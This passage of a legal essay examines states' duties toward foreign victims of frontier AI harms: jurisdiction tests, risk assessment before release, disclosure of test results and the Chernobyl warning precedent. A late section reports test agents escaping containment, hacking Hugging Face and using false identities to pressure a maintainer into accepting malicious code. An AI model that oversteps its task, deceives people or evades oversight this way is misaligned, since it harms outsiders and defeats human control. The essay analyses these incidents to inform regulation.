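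In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to take the same approach in *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others*. Six young people from Portugal had complained about heatwaves and wildfires, which they blamed on the emissions of 33 states. They proposed that a state should have jurisdiction if it controls people's "Convention interests", meaning those protected by the European Convention (Oxford Human Rights Hub, *Extraterritorial Human Rights and Climate Change at the ECtHR*). The court objected that this would extend states' duties to people almost anywhere in the world. It found that only Portugal had jurisdiction, because the applicants lived there. The complaint against Portugal failed because they had not tried the Portuguese courts.

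A contributor to Verfassungsblog finds it odd that general international law may attribute harmful conduct to a state, yet the victims can't complain under the Convention because the state controls only the source of the harm and not them. The control-of-source test also puts the duty on the government that can do something about the harm. The court's concern is still fair, because the test would hardly limit jurisdiction if it brought all of humanity within that of every large emitter.

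An AI accident at one hospital has a known source and a few hundred identifiable victims, so hearing their claim wouldn't require the court to allow claims from everybody. But in *M.N. v. Belgium* (2020), the court turned away even a single Syrian family. They had applied for visas at the Belgian embassy in Beirut, and Belgian officials had refused them. Landmark Chambers' *Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights* reports that the effect of a national decision on people living abroad was not enough to create jurisdiction. The court seems unlikely to make an exception for AI.

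### General Comment 36 and the American reading

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has more than 170 parties, including the United States. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it. The Human Rights Committee, a group of independent experts, monitors the Covenant and publishes general comments on its meaning. General Comment 36, on the right to life, interprets jurisdiction broadly. Under the comment, a state has duties to people abroad if its activities affect their right to life in a "direct and reasonably foreseeable" way, and it must make sure that companies based in its territory also respect those people's right to life. The comment is influential but not legally binding.

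The United States rejects this view. Article 2 of the Covenant protects individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", and the American government reads the "and" to mean that a person must meet both conditions. Eleanor Roosevelt proposed the reference to territory in 1950, because the United States didn't want to guarantee Covenant rights in the countries it was occupying. Most other lawyers think that either condition is enough. In 2004 the International Court of Justice held that the Covenant also covers what a state does in exercising its jurisdiction abroad. The court's climate opinion also drew on human rights law, as E-International Relations (2025) stresses, but the wording of each treaty still determines whom it protects.

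The history of the American Convention gives some support to the United States' narrow reading of the Covenant. An early draft had nearly the same words as the Covenant, but the conference that adopted the Convention in 1969 removed "territory". The Inter-American Court concluded that removing the word widened the Convention's protection. If so, its presence in the Covenant presumably narrows the protection there.

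In 2010 Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, told the US government that its reading of the Covenant was wrong. He thought the Covenant requires a state to *respect* the rights of people it controls abroad, but that the duty to *ensure* rights, which includes protecting people from private companies, is mostly limited to the state's own territory. The government kept its position, but even Koh's reading would not have protected the patients in Kenya from a private developer.

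### A disabled hospital

Suppose a company in state A develops a model and runs an agent on it. Nobody intends harm, but the agent gets into hospital systems in state B and shuts them down, and several patients die.

| Test | Are the patients within A's jurisdiction? |
|---|---|
| Control of territory or of a person | No, because A has no troops in B and is holding nobody there |
| Control of the source of harm | Yes, if A could have stopped the agent or required safeguards, and the harm was foreseeable |
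| Direct and foreseeable effect on life (General Comment 36) | Probably, though less clearly if a criminal misused the model |
| Presence in the territory as well as jurisdiction (United States) | No |

The result under the traditional test might be different if A's intelligence service had used the agent to kill a particular patient. In 2021 the European Court held that Russia had jurisdiction over Alexander Litvinenko, whom its agents had poisoned in London.

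A complaint about stolen data might also be easier to bring in Europe than one about deaths. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), two men living abroad complained that British intelligence might have intercepted their messages. The European Court held that Britain had jurisdiction because any interference with their privacy took place in Britain, where the agency would have intercepted and searched the messages. By the same reasoning, patients could perhaps complain if a government agency in A used an AI model to copy their records and search them in A. The duty of prevention, by contrast, covers deaths much more clearly than copied files.

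Survivors and the relatives of the dead could complain, but where they could do so depends on which state A is:

| State A | Main body open to the patients | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Inter-American Commission on Human Rights | It can only make recommendations |
| China | None | China has accepted no UN procedure for individual complaints |
| South Korea | Human Rights Committee | Its decisions are not binding |
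| France | European Court; Human Rights Committee | The court would find no jurisdiction; the committee's decisions are not binding |
| Britain | European Court | The court would find no jurisdiction |

The United States builds the most frontier models but has never ratified the American Convention, so the Inter-American Court, which has the most generous test for duties to people abroad, can't hear a case against it. The Inter-American Commission, a separate body, can examine complaints against the United States under the American Declaration of 1948, and has done so over American military operations abroad. The United States regards the Declaration as non-binding.

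Patients would normally have to sue in A's courts before going to any of these bodies, which is expensive for people in another country. They could then argue that A let the company release the model without proper safeguards, failed to warn the hospital, or failed to investigate the deaths. The failure to warn could be the easiest to prove. The European Court's strictest test, from *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), is whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk" to the lives of particular people. A regulator that has learned that an agent is inside a hospital's network knows of such a risk.

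The patients also have a claim against their own state, B, which certainly has jurisdiction over them. B must make its hospitals protect patients' lives, for instance by keeping equipment that works offline. This claim is much easier to bring, but it puts the burden on a government that had no say in how the company built the model.

### From an uncertain catastrophe to a duty to regulate

Druzin and colleagues make a bolder argument, about human extinction rather than accidents at hospitals:

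1. The precautionary principle applies to serious threats to human life in general, and not only to threats to the environment.
2. AI may threaten humanity with extinction. Nobody knows how likely this is, but many experts take it seriously.
3. The right to life requires states to act against grave threats before these are certain or imminent.
4. States must therefore regulate AI development, by private companies as well as by their own laboratories, without waiting for proof.

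They support the first premise by citing treaties on chemicals and biotechnology and the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety. They concede that some lawyers think the principle applies only to the environment. This disagreement matters little, because due diligence already requires a state to heed plausible signs of danger.

The third premise has mixed support. Under General Comment 36, states should deal with "reasonably foreseeable" threats to life, and may violate the right to life even if nobody dies. The European Court also applied a duty to protect life to dangerous activities, such as running a rubbish tip, in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004). But experts had warned the authorities about the risk of a methane explosion two years before one killed 39 people, so there was little uncertainty about the danger. In *Balmer-Schafroth v. Switzerland* (1997), people living near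 a nuclear power station lost because they had not shown that it put them in specific and imminent danger.

Druzin and colleagues also cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the Human Rights Committee considered a threat to life from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. The committee found that Australia had violated the islanders' rights to their homes and culture, but not their right to life, partly because there was still time to protect them. A government could make the same argument about AI, but it would then have to use the remaining time to protect people.

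The argument is weakest where it moves from a "non-zero" risk to a legal duty. Nearly every new technology has some chance of causing a disaster, and so does giving one up, which was Sunstein's objection to strong versions of precaution. The legal tests require a threat that is foreseeable or at least plausible, which is more than a non-zero risk. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey is relevant, but it measures how many researchers think such a catastrophe is possible, not how likely it is. The break-ins by agents in 2026 are better evidence that developers can lose control of their systems, though they fall far short of showing that this could lead to extinction.

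Critics such as the law professor John McGinnis object that the benefits of AI are certain and the existential risk is speculative. Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein, whose criticism of precaution McGinnis relies on, makes an exception for catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability, where he accepts a large margin of safety achieved by the least costly means. This is a good argument for testing and supervision, but it doesn't support their further suggestion that no AI product should go on the market until its potential adverse effects are fully understood. No frontier model would meet that standard, and Druzin and colleagues admit that too few states support putting the burden of proof on the developer.

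To show that the duty extends to people abroad, they rely mainly on the Inter-American opinion, which they think "clearly" applies to AI. *Duarte Agostinho* makes this much less clear in Europe. Jurisdiction matters least for extinction, the danger they have in mind, because it would kill Americans too, and the United States owes Americans protection on any reading of the Covenant. Rules that protected Americans from extinction would also protect everyone else. The patients in state B are in a weaker legal position, because their deaths would leave A's population unharmed.

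The argument supports some disclosure, although Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation open. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the European Court found that Romania had violated the right to private and family life of people living near a gold mine by failing to assess the mine's risks properly or inform the public. Cyanide from the mine had also poisoned rivers in Hungary, but the applicants lived in Romania, so the court did not have to decide what Romania owed Hungarians. In *MOX Plant* (2001), which concerned a British nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered Britain and Ireland to exchange information about the plant's risks. No court has yet recognised a right of individuals abroad to be told about the risks of AI. Such a right would have to combine the protection of individuals in *Tătar* with the protection of a neighbouring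 state in *MOX Plant*.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. According to the Council of Europe (2026), it is the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty requires parties to assess and manage the risks of AI systems and to provide remedies for people whose rights these systems violate. It doesn't specifically address human extinction.

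The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party may either apply the same obligations or take "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that Norway chose to apply the same obligations and Ukraine chose other measures. The European Union will use its AI Act for systems that companies offer or use in the Union, so its commitment would not cover a model that a European company sold only in Africa.

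Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, although these activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law. The convention does not cover national defence either, so a state could exclude much of a national AI programme from it. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights. Agents have already escaped from test environments into other organisations' systems, so the convention should still cover a good deal of frontier development under this testing exception.

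The convention was not in force in late October 2026. It needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe member states, but only one of its 21 signatories, the European Union, had ratified it. The United States and Britain have signed, but China and South Korea have not. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian analysis ("Signing is easy, complying is harder"), notes that signatories must already avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A signatory can end this duty by announcing that it won't ratify.

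If the convention enters into force, its parties are to exchange information about AI's significant effects on human rights "as appropriate", which leaves them a lot of discretion. A conference of the parties will interpret the treaty and monitor how states carry it out, but Portfolio points out that the conference is not a court and cannot impose sanctions. The patients in state B could not bring a complaint to it.

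## Testing before release and sharing the results

Before a government approves a dam or an oil refinery, it usually requires a study of the damage the project could do. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) trace this requirement to American law of the 1970s. If the damage could cross a border, the state of origin needs a *prior assessment* of the risk to other states. It also has to tell those states about any serious risk before approving the project. The same procedure could specify which tests and warnings the general duty of care requires for frontier AI, but a model differs from a dam in ways that affect nearly every step.

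### A road beside a river

In October 2010 Nicaragua began dredging the San Juan River, which forms part of its border with Costa Rica. Two months later Costa Rica began building a road that follows the river for 108 kilometres. Each country accused the other of failing to assess the damage its project might do across the border. The International Court of Justice decided both complaints in its *Judgment of 16 December 2015* (2015).

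Under the judgment, a state must find out whether there is a risk of significant harm before it starts an activity that might damage another state's environment. If there is, it must carry out an environmental impact assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify the other state and consult it in good faith, where this is necessary to decide on precautions. The court had required assessments for industrial projects in *Pulp Mills*, and this judgment extended the requirement to any proposed activity that may have a significant effect across a border.

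Nicaragua won the dispute over its dredging. Its 2006 study had found that the work would not significantly affect the flow of a Costa Rican river, and experts for both sides later agreed. Because there was no risk of significant harm, Nicaragua did not have to carry out a full assessment or warn Costa Rica.

The court ruled that Costa Rica should have assessed the road's environmental risks before building it. Costa Rica argued that an emergency had left no time for an assessment, but it had declared the emergency only after work began, and the court found no emergency. The judges did not decide whether a real emergency would excuse a state. Costa Rica had also produced several studies, one of them about three years into construction, but these did not count because they measured the effects of stretches already built instead of the risk of future harm.

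Costa Rica broke the law by not assessing the risk from a road it built along the San Juan River, even though Nicaragua could not prove that the road had done significant damage. Sediment from the road made up at most 2 per cent of the river's load, according to the International Court of Justice's press release on the judgment, *Construction of a Road in Costa Rica along the San Juan River* (2015). The idea that failing to assess a risk could itself be a breach was once controversial. Pemmaraju recounts that Robert Quentin-Baxter, the International Law Commission's first rapporteur on the subject, had proposed that missing a procedural step should not by itself give other states a right of action.

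Nicaragua won only a declaration that Costa Rica had acted wrongfully. The court also declined to examine whether Costa Rica should have notified Nicaragua, because the duty to notify depends on what an assessment finds, and Costa Rica had not done one. So a state that never assesses the danger can avoid a finding that it failed to warn anyone, which seems to reward the worse failure.

The court was discussing environmental harm, which may not include disabling a hospital. A state complaining about AI could cite the Commission's wider definition of harm as evidence of customary law, or argue that the reason for the court's rule applies to any kind of harm. The second argument is rather strong, because a state can't take care to prevent a danger it has never looked for.

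### Deciding which models to assess

The International Law Commission expects a state to look for signs of danger, such as the substances a factory uses or how close it is to a border, but not to assess everything that happens on its territory. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (1991), usually called the Espoo Convention, relies mainly on a list of projects that includes oil refineries and thermal power stations.

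AI is not on the Espoo Convention's list of activities, and neither the United States nor China is a party. Two parties can agree to treat an unlisted activity as if it were listed. But the treaty excludes effects "exclusively of a global nature", so it might cover an AI agent that damages hospitals in a few countries but not a worldwide loss of control. In 2010 Micronesia, in the Pacific, tried to use assessment procedures to stop a coal-fired power station as far away as the Czech Republic because of the plant's effect on the islands' climate.

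Governments tend to screen AI systems first by the amount of computation used to train them. Closeness to a border doesn't help, because an agent in California can reach Nairobi as easily as Nevada. Computation is counted in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. South Korea uses about 10²⁶ operations as a reference point, along with a system's capability and its effect on society, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an essay from the GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva. A Chinese standards framework has a special tier near the same figure, and the European Union's threshold is a tenth of that.

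A government can apply a computation threshold before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. But the threshold measures a model's size rather than its danger, and it goes out of date as developers learn to do more with less computation.

A model can also become more dangerous without any further training. The Commission requires a new authorisation for any major change to a risky activity, such as the large-scale use of new technology in an existing plant. Giving a model control of a web browser and a bank account should probably count as a major change, as should publishing weights that the company had kept on its servers.

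### When to test, and who decides

Engineers can predict many of a road's effects from the plans. It is much harder to predict a model's abilities before training, and by the time there is something to test, the developer may already be using it internally. Under the Costa Rica judgment an assessment has to come before the activity, so a single test just before release is too late for whatever happens earlier. A state could require an assessment at three points:

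| Assessment before | What might harm people abroad | What the state could require |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Thieves steal the weights, or an agent escapes while it is learning | A forecast based on earlier models, and checks on security and isolation |
| Internal use | An agent with access to the company's network reaches other organisations | Tests in isolation, then limits on what the agent may do |
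| Release | People misuse the model, or it fails in foreign public services | Tests of the safeguards, including in other languages and on foreign systems |

The Commission lets states decide who carries out the assessment. Normally the operator does it under government guidelines. But the Commission presumes that the state will appoint an authority to evaluate the results and will accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions. Developers could therefore test their own models, but the state couldn't excuse a careless assessment by saying it had trusted the company's report.

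The procedure also depends on a government deciding whether the activity may go ahead. Under Article 6 of the Commission's articles, risky activities need the state's authorisation, and Article 7 requires the state to base its decision on the assessment. The United States has rejected this approach for AI. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 sets up voluntary testing and rules out mandatory licensing, GCSP reports.

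A treaty like Espoo applies only to activities that need a decision from a public authority, so a country could avoid notifying others about an unlisted activity by not requiring permission for it. The customary rule in the Costa Rica judgment seems to have no such gap, because the state has to look for risks before the activity starts, whatever its licensing law says.

### What tests at home can miss

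The International Court of Justice confirmed in 2015 that each state's own law largely determines what an assessment must contain. A government could therefore set its developers an easy test, conducted in English on American equipment.

Safety tests run only in English can miss failures in other languages. In 2023, researchers at Brown University found that GPT-4 often answered dangerous requests in languages such as Zulu after refusing the same requests in English. Newer models may do better, but developers can't tell by testing only in English. A model might also give good medical advice in English but bad advice in Swahili.

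Foreign infrastructure is harder to test. A hospital in Nairobi may run older software than a hospital in Boston, and an agent that does no damage in one could crash the other's systems. Countries also differ in how well they can cope when something goes wrong. A government with a large cybersecurity agency may judge an attack manageable even though it would overwhelm a country with only a few specialists.

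Under the Espoo Convention, the affected state has to supply information about its own environment if the state of origin asks for it and needs it for the assessment. A similar rule for AI would require Kenya to describe its hospital systems to American testers. Kenya might reasonably refuse to give a foreign government a guide to its weaknesses. It would be safer to give Kenyan testers supervised access to the model, so they could test it on copies of their own systems and report only the failures. This requires staff and computers that many countries don't have, and the developer would have to let foreign officials use an unreleased model.

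The Espoo Convention's minimum requirements for an assessment would help even where nobody abroad can run tests. An assessment must describe the methods and assumptions behind its predictions and, where appropriate, reasonable alternatives, including not going ahead. It must also identify gaps in knowledge and include a summary for non-specialists. A Kenyan official would then know, for example, if American testers had never tried a model in Swahili.

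### Notice, a six-month wait and no veto

If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, Article 8 of the Commission's articles requires the state of origin to notify the states likely to be affected. It must also send them the available technical information, including the raw results and the analysis it relied on. With both, foreign experts can check whether the conclusion follows from the tests. If it discovers only later that another country is at risk, the state of origin must notify that country then.

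Espoo requires notice earlier, as soon as possible and no later than when the state informs its own public. The affected state can then take part in the assessment instead of only receiving the result. This suits AI better, because foreign governments know things about their languages and hospitals that the testers don't. But if the affected state doesn't answer by the deadline in the notice, it loses its right to take part. A small ministry that received dozens of notices a year might leave some unread and lose that right.

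Under Article 8, the state of origin must not decide on authorisation until the affected state has replied, for which the Commission allows up to six months. That is reasonable for studying a dam, but for AI it would cause a long queue. Delo counts 59 notable American models in 2025, more than the 50 given earlier. If each had to wait six months, about 30 would be waiting at any time (59 × ½). A 30-day wait would reduce that to about five. Not all of these are frontier models, so the real queue would be shorter, but a developer might still have a successor ready before the first model came out. Developers in countries that didn't wait would get ahead, and people who could benefit from the model would have to wait too.

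Six months is a maximum, though, so states could agree on a shorter period. They could also give notice in two parts. The state of origin could send the first when training starts, describing the planned system and tests, and foreign governments could object or ask for other tests during training. They would then need only a few weeks to study the results before release. For a later version without major changes, a short update might be enough.

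Article 9 requires the states concerned to consult if any of them asks, and to do so in good faith, with a willingness to change their positions. For AI, the affected state might ask for better safeguards in its language, time to repair its hospitals' software, or a release without open weights, but it has no veto. The International Law Commission worried that a state with a veto could paralyse the talks in bad faith. That risk is greater with AI because nearly every country could claim to be affected. Consulting them one by one would be impossible, so the state of origin would probably have to consult through an international organisation.

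A state that receives no notice can ask the state of origin to take what the Commission calls a "second look". Under Article 11 it must have reasonable grounds and document them. If the state of origin still sees no duty to notify, it must give documented reasons, and consult if the other state isn't satisfied. During these talks it must introduce feasible precautions on request and, where appropriate, suspend the activity for a reasonable period. This is the closest the articles come to letting an affected state stop an activity. The evidence requirement, though, is much easier to meet for a released model than for a secret one. Kenya could document failures of a chatbot that its hospitals already use, but it would rarely have evidence about a model inside a laboratory.

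Under the Espoo Convention, states that disagree about whether there is a serious risk can take the question to a commission of inquiry. Romania asked for the first commission in 2004, over a canal that Ukraine was building in the Danube delta. A similar panel of AI experts could be useful, because governments may disagree about what the same test results mean.

After the consultations, a party to Espoo must consider the results and any comments from abroad when making its decision, and send the affected state its reasons. People in the affected state must have the same opportunity to take part as the party's own public. According to a UNECE leaflet, their objections have to reach the authority that decides. Article 13 of the Commission's articles similarly requires states to inform the people at risk, at home or abroad, and find out what they think. For a frontier model, this could mean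 publishing a summary in several languages and accepting comments before release. This would give the farmer in Malawi a way to object, though it wouldn't amount to consent.

The duty continues after approval. A later study of the project's effects is optional under the Espoo procedure, as another UNECE brochure notes, but the International Court of Justice requires monitoring throughout a project's life where necessary. Article 12 requires both sides to keep exchanging relevant information, so a hospital's report of a failure should reach the state of origin. The exchange may have to continue after the activity ends, and the Commission gives the example of nuclear waste that remains dangerous after a plant has closed. Open weights are similar because a company can stop supporting a model but can't take back the copies. They are also harder to monitor because, as Delo points out, the developer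 sees much less of how people use and alter a model once it is published.

### Whom the tests of 2026 protect

The American order of June 2026, which concentrates on cybersecurity, directs federal agencies to design a framework under which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a frontier model before release. According to Delo, the later White House accord with leading AI companies leaves most testing to the companies and does not require them to notify regulators. As GCSP and Delo describe them, neither measure gives foreign governments a right to see the test results.

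The American government has little money for testing. Delo reports that the main federal testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, while Britain's AI Security Institute has nearly $90 million. The American budget comes to about $254,000 for each of the 59 notable American models Delo counts. Britain produced only one notable model that year, so its institute has to examine mostly foreign ones. This work helps protect people, above all Britons, from foreign models, but the institute has no legal power to make developers hand over a model, and companies can stop cooperating if the results embarrass them.

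The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of the most capable models, including a duty to evaluate them. It defines systemic risk partly by a model's impact "on the Union market", and applies to models that companies place on that market. The Act would not require a European company that sold a model only in Africa to evaluate it. China's 2023 rules on generative AI are similarly limited. They apply to services for the public in mainland China and exclude technology that a company develops but does not offer there.

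Chinese regulators have recently called for safety tests and protection against loss of control, but responsibility is divided among several agencies. Some of them lack technical skills, according to Delo, while many of the best experts work at private institutes that can't demand access to companies' models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI have a framework that requires tests for extreme risks before release, GCSP reports, but it isn't legally binding.

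GCSP sees growing agreement that frontier models should be tested for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and systems their operators cannot control. Its evidence includes laws, guidance, company frameworks and a draft American bill. This shows that governments worry about the same dangers, but it is much weaker evidence that they accept a duty to test.

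People abroad benefit from national tests. If British testers find that a model helps with biological weapons and the developer fixes it, the fix normally protects users and potential victims everywhere. This works best for dangers that also threaten the testing state, and badly for failures in Swahili or on Kenyan hospital systems, because nobody in Washington, London, Brussels or Beijing has to look for them. People abroad also may not get the safer version of a model if the company offers it only in strictly regulated markets.

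Joint testing does more to fill this gap. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. A network of national institutes that includes representatives from Kenya has also tested models in ten languages, including Swahili. Those models were already public, so the results could not influence their release, and participation was voluntary. But the exercise showed that countries without frontier developers can contribute expertise that the developers' home states lack.

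### Secrets and dangerous results

A state may have good reasons to keep some test results secret. Article 14 of the International Law Commission's articles allows it to withhold some information, but it must still cooperate in good faith and provide as much as possible. The Commission calls this a narrow exception to the duties to notify, exchange information and inform the public. The exception does not cover the duty to assess, so a state can't use secrecy as an excuse for not testing.

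The exception for withholding information is worded a little unevenly, as printed in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. Information about national security or industrial secrets has to be "vital", but information "concerning intellectual property" apparently doesn't. A developer could claim that almost everything about a model concerns its intellectual property. The Commission also notes that national law normally determines what counts as an industrial secret, so the state of origin partly defines its own exception.

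However, a state can give most warnings without revealing these secrets. For example, it can report that a model helps attackers break into a certain kind of hospital equipment without disclosing the model's weights, training data or the attack itself. According to the Commission, even a state that withholds information should generally describe the risk and the type and extent of the possible harm. That should usually be enough for another government to know which systems to protect.

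Military AI is much more difficult, because secrecy and defence exemptions may keep outsiders from seeing some of the most dangerous systems. Espoo leaves national secrecy laws untouched and, unlike Article 14, does not require states to share as much information as possible. Its 2003 protocol, which extends the treaty's principles to government plans and programmes, could be a model for assessing a whole national AI programme in advance, but it exempts plans that serve only national defence. The EU's AI Act likewise excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

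The Commission's articles contain no general military exemption. A military laboratory that trains a cyber agent can hardly describe the agent's abilities to countries it may be used against. But the laboratory can still have government reviewers from outside the programme assess whether the agent could escape during training. Foreign states couldn't check the result, so they would have to trust a rival's assurance that competent reviewers had assessed the risk.

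The third reason for secrecy is that test results may help attackers. Article 14 mentions only the national security of the state of origin, so it doesn't obviously cover a result that endangers Kenya but not the United States. But nobody at risk is served by publishing instructions for an attack. The Commission accepts that confidentiality may limit public participation and leaves states to choose appropriate means of informing the public. The real question is who should receive the details. The main options are:

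- *Graded disclosure.* The public gets a general account, foreign governments get more, and the people who can repair the weakness get the technical details. The Chinese company Z.ai and Concordia are preparing a comparable scheme for releasing the models themselves, Delo reports. Models in its green zone are safe to publish, those in the yellow zone come out in stages with access for vetted researchers, and those in the red zone wait for a review.
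- *A trusted intermediary.* An international organisation or testing institute sees the full results and tells governments only what they need to do.
- *Summaries.* Regulators and affected operators get confidential technical reports, and everyone else gets a short account of the danger and of what the test did not cover. The opinion piece Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* recommends a version of this for reporting incidents.

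Under graded disclosure, a state must decide how much to tell each government. The United States would presumably tell Britain more than Malawi, although Malawi may need the information more. Keeping the group small does reduce the risk of leaks. Suppose, for illustration, that each government has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking a result. The chance of at least one leak is then about 5 per cent with five recipients (1 − 0.99⁵) and about 85 per cent with 190, so a state that shares an attack method with every government should expect attackers to get it.

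An intermediary reduces the number of recipients without favouring allies. But it would need the trust of both the United States and China, and its files would be a valuable target for spies. If it belonged to one state, as the British institute does, other governments might suspect that it kept the most useful discoveries for that state's intelligence services. Poor countries would also have to accept its advice without seeing the evidence.

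A vague summary is useless. A hospital can't act on a sentence like "The model presents elevated cyber risks." The state of origin also has an incentive to make its companies' models look safe, and someone who sees only the summary can't check its claims. The Espoo Convention's requirement to state methods and gaps in knowledge would make omissions easier to notice.

It seems best to give the details quickly to those who can repair a weakness, whichever country they are in, while giving governments enough to plan and the public a summary. The secrecy should end once a repair is in place, which is roughly how software companies treat newly found security flaws. This is harder with open-weight models, because nobody can repair all the copies. The details may remain dangerous for years, and affected states may have to rely on a general warning for just as long.

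### Tests that reached outside systems

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute gave advanced AI agents a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond their instructions and took actions against real people and online projects. The institute counted 19 such actions, including one agent's attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project. The agent used false identities to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer, who refused. The institute published the case on 4 August and found no resulting harm, Eurasia Review reports.

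The testers had allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards to find the limits of what the agents could do, so the figures don't show how often ordinary commercial products would behave like this. But the figures are alarming for anyone who runs tests under similar conditions. If each run independently has about an 8 per cent chance of an unauthorised action, the chance of at least one in a series of 20 runs is about 82 per cent (1 − 0.918²⁰). Testers should therefore expect one.

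The agents that hacked Hugging Face in July were also taking a cybersecurity test, run by OpenAI. As with the Medicare intrusion, other states could complain only about how the United States supervised OpenAI. The British institute, however, is part of the government, so its conduct counts as Britain's own. If the maintainer of the open-source project lived abroad, Britain itself exposed a foreigner to the danger while trying to make AI safer.

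Testing can therefore be risky enough to need a prior assessment. Before a test begins, the state should make sure somebody has asked what the agent could reach outside the test environment, who might be harmed and how quickly the testers could stop it. By 1 October the institute had publicly described additional layers of network isolation, real-time monitoring and safer test designs. These improvements are welcome, but like Costa Rica's studies of its road, they can't replace an assessment that should have come first. It's less clear that the institute breached a legal duty in July, since it may not have foreseen a risk of *significant* harm abroad. After the institute's August report and the attack on Hugging Face, Britain and other states with testing programmes can't easily claim that they were unaware of that risk.

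Testing an agent in complete isolation is safer but less informative, because an agent that behaves well in isolation may behave differently with access to the internet. Testers can start in isolation and then use realistic copies of outside systems, or real systems whose owners have agreed to take part. If they still need the open internet, they should avoid endangering outsiders by limiting what the agent can do there and having someone watch it who can stop it immediately.

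Three American agencies published voluntary practices on 16 October for cases where a highly capable agent takes significant action that breaks the limits of its task or of human oversight, without an order from an operator or attacker. The practices are mainly for training and evaluation, and they recommend checking that containment works before activity resumes. In addition to a clean restart, Eurasia Review would ask the organisation to show that it has withdrawn the agent's access, inspected the affected systems and tested the improved controls on a comparable challenge.

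Safe testing needs expensive equipment and experienced staff, so strict rules could leave it to a few rich governments and the developers. Eurasia Review suggests shared testing facilities to reduce this burden. These could also let Kenyan testers, for example, try an unreleased model on copies of their hospitals' systems in a secure laboratory abroad, without the developer sending them the weights or Kenya building its own laboratory.

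## How states came to warn each other of nuclear accidents

Tests can't prevent every accident, so people abroad also depend on prompt warnings. In 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted a treaty that requires such warnings for nuclear accidents. The treaty is the closest precedent for notifying other states of AI incidents, and later accidents have exposed its weaknesses.

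### Chernobyl's first three days

Reactor 4 of the Chernobyl power station, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in the early hours of Saturday 26 April 1986. The Soviet leadership knew the same day. The first deputy minister of power reported the explosion to the Communist Party's Central Committee in a memo, *Concerning the accident at unit Nº 4 of the Chernobyl AEhS* (Makukhin, 1986).

The wind carried the fallout towards Scandinavia. Instruments in Finland picked it up on Sunday, but the alarm came from Sweden on Monday morning, when a worker's clothes set off a radiation detector at the Forsmark nuclear power station. The station evacuated 600 people, according to *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident* (Christensen, 1986). Engineers first suspected their own reactors and didn't rule them out until mid-afternoon.

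The Swedes then looked at the wind patterns and asked Moscow for an explanation. *Deadly Meltdown* (Greenwald, 1986) reported that Soviet officials denied for six hours that anything had happened. At 9 p.m., about 67 hours after the explosion, a Moscow newscaster read out a four-sentence statement. It said that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl, that the authorities were dealing with it and helping those affected, and that a government commission had been set up. It did not mention radiation.

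Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet inquiry, later blamed the delay on a failure to understand the scale of the accident and to realise that contamination would cross the border. Confusion may explain the first hours, but the authorities evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat on Sunday afternoon. By then they knew the release was dangerous, and they still told nobody abroad.

### What the delay cost

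A warning could not have stopped the cloud, so much of the damage would have happened anyway. West European governments put their losses at hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly from contaminated food, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986).

The delay left the neighbours less time to prepare. Iodine tablets or solution can keep the thyroid gland from absorbing radioactive iodine, but they work best if people take them shortly before exposure or within a few hours of it. Poland announced iodine for children up to 16 and banned milk from cows fed on fresh grass only after the cloud had arrived. If it had been warned on Saturday, it could have supplied pharmacies with iodine and moved cows into barns before then.

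Nobody knows how much illness an earlier warning would have prevented outside the Soviet Union. Greenwald reported that Swedes had probably received a dose equal to one or two chest X-rays. But governments had to choose precautions without knowing what the reactor had released or whether it was still burning. Romania told people to stay at home and avoid rainwater, while the Austrian state of Carinthia asked pregnant women and small children to stay indoors. The Soviet Union later refused to consider compensation, partly because it thought the food restrictions had been unnecessary. That argument is weak, because the Soviet government had withheld the information its neighbours needed to judge which precautions were necessary.

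### Five months to a treaty

The American secretary of state, George Shultz, said that international law already obliged the Soviet Union to inform others promptly. The *Corfu Channel* judgment supports his claim, since Albania had to warn ships about the mines. But no worldwide treaty specified what a state had to report after a nuclear accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, had published guidelines on this in 1984, which the Soviet Union had helped to draft. The agency's head, Hans Blix, said "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation" when asked what a treaty would have changed.

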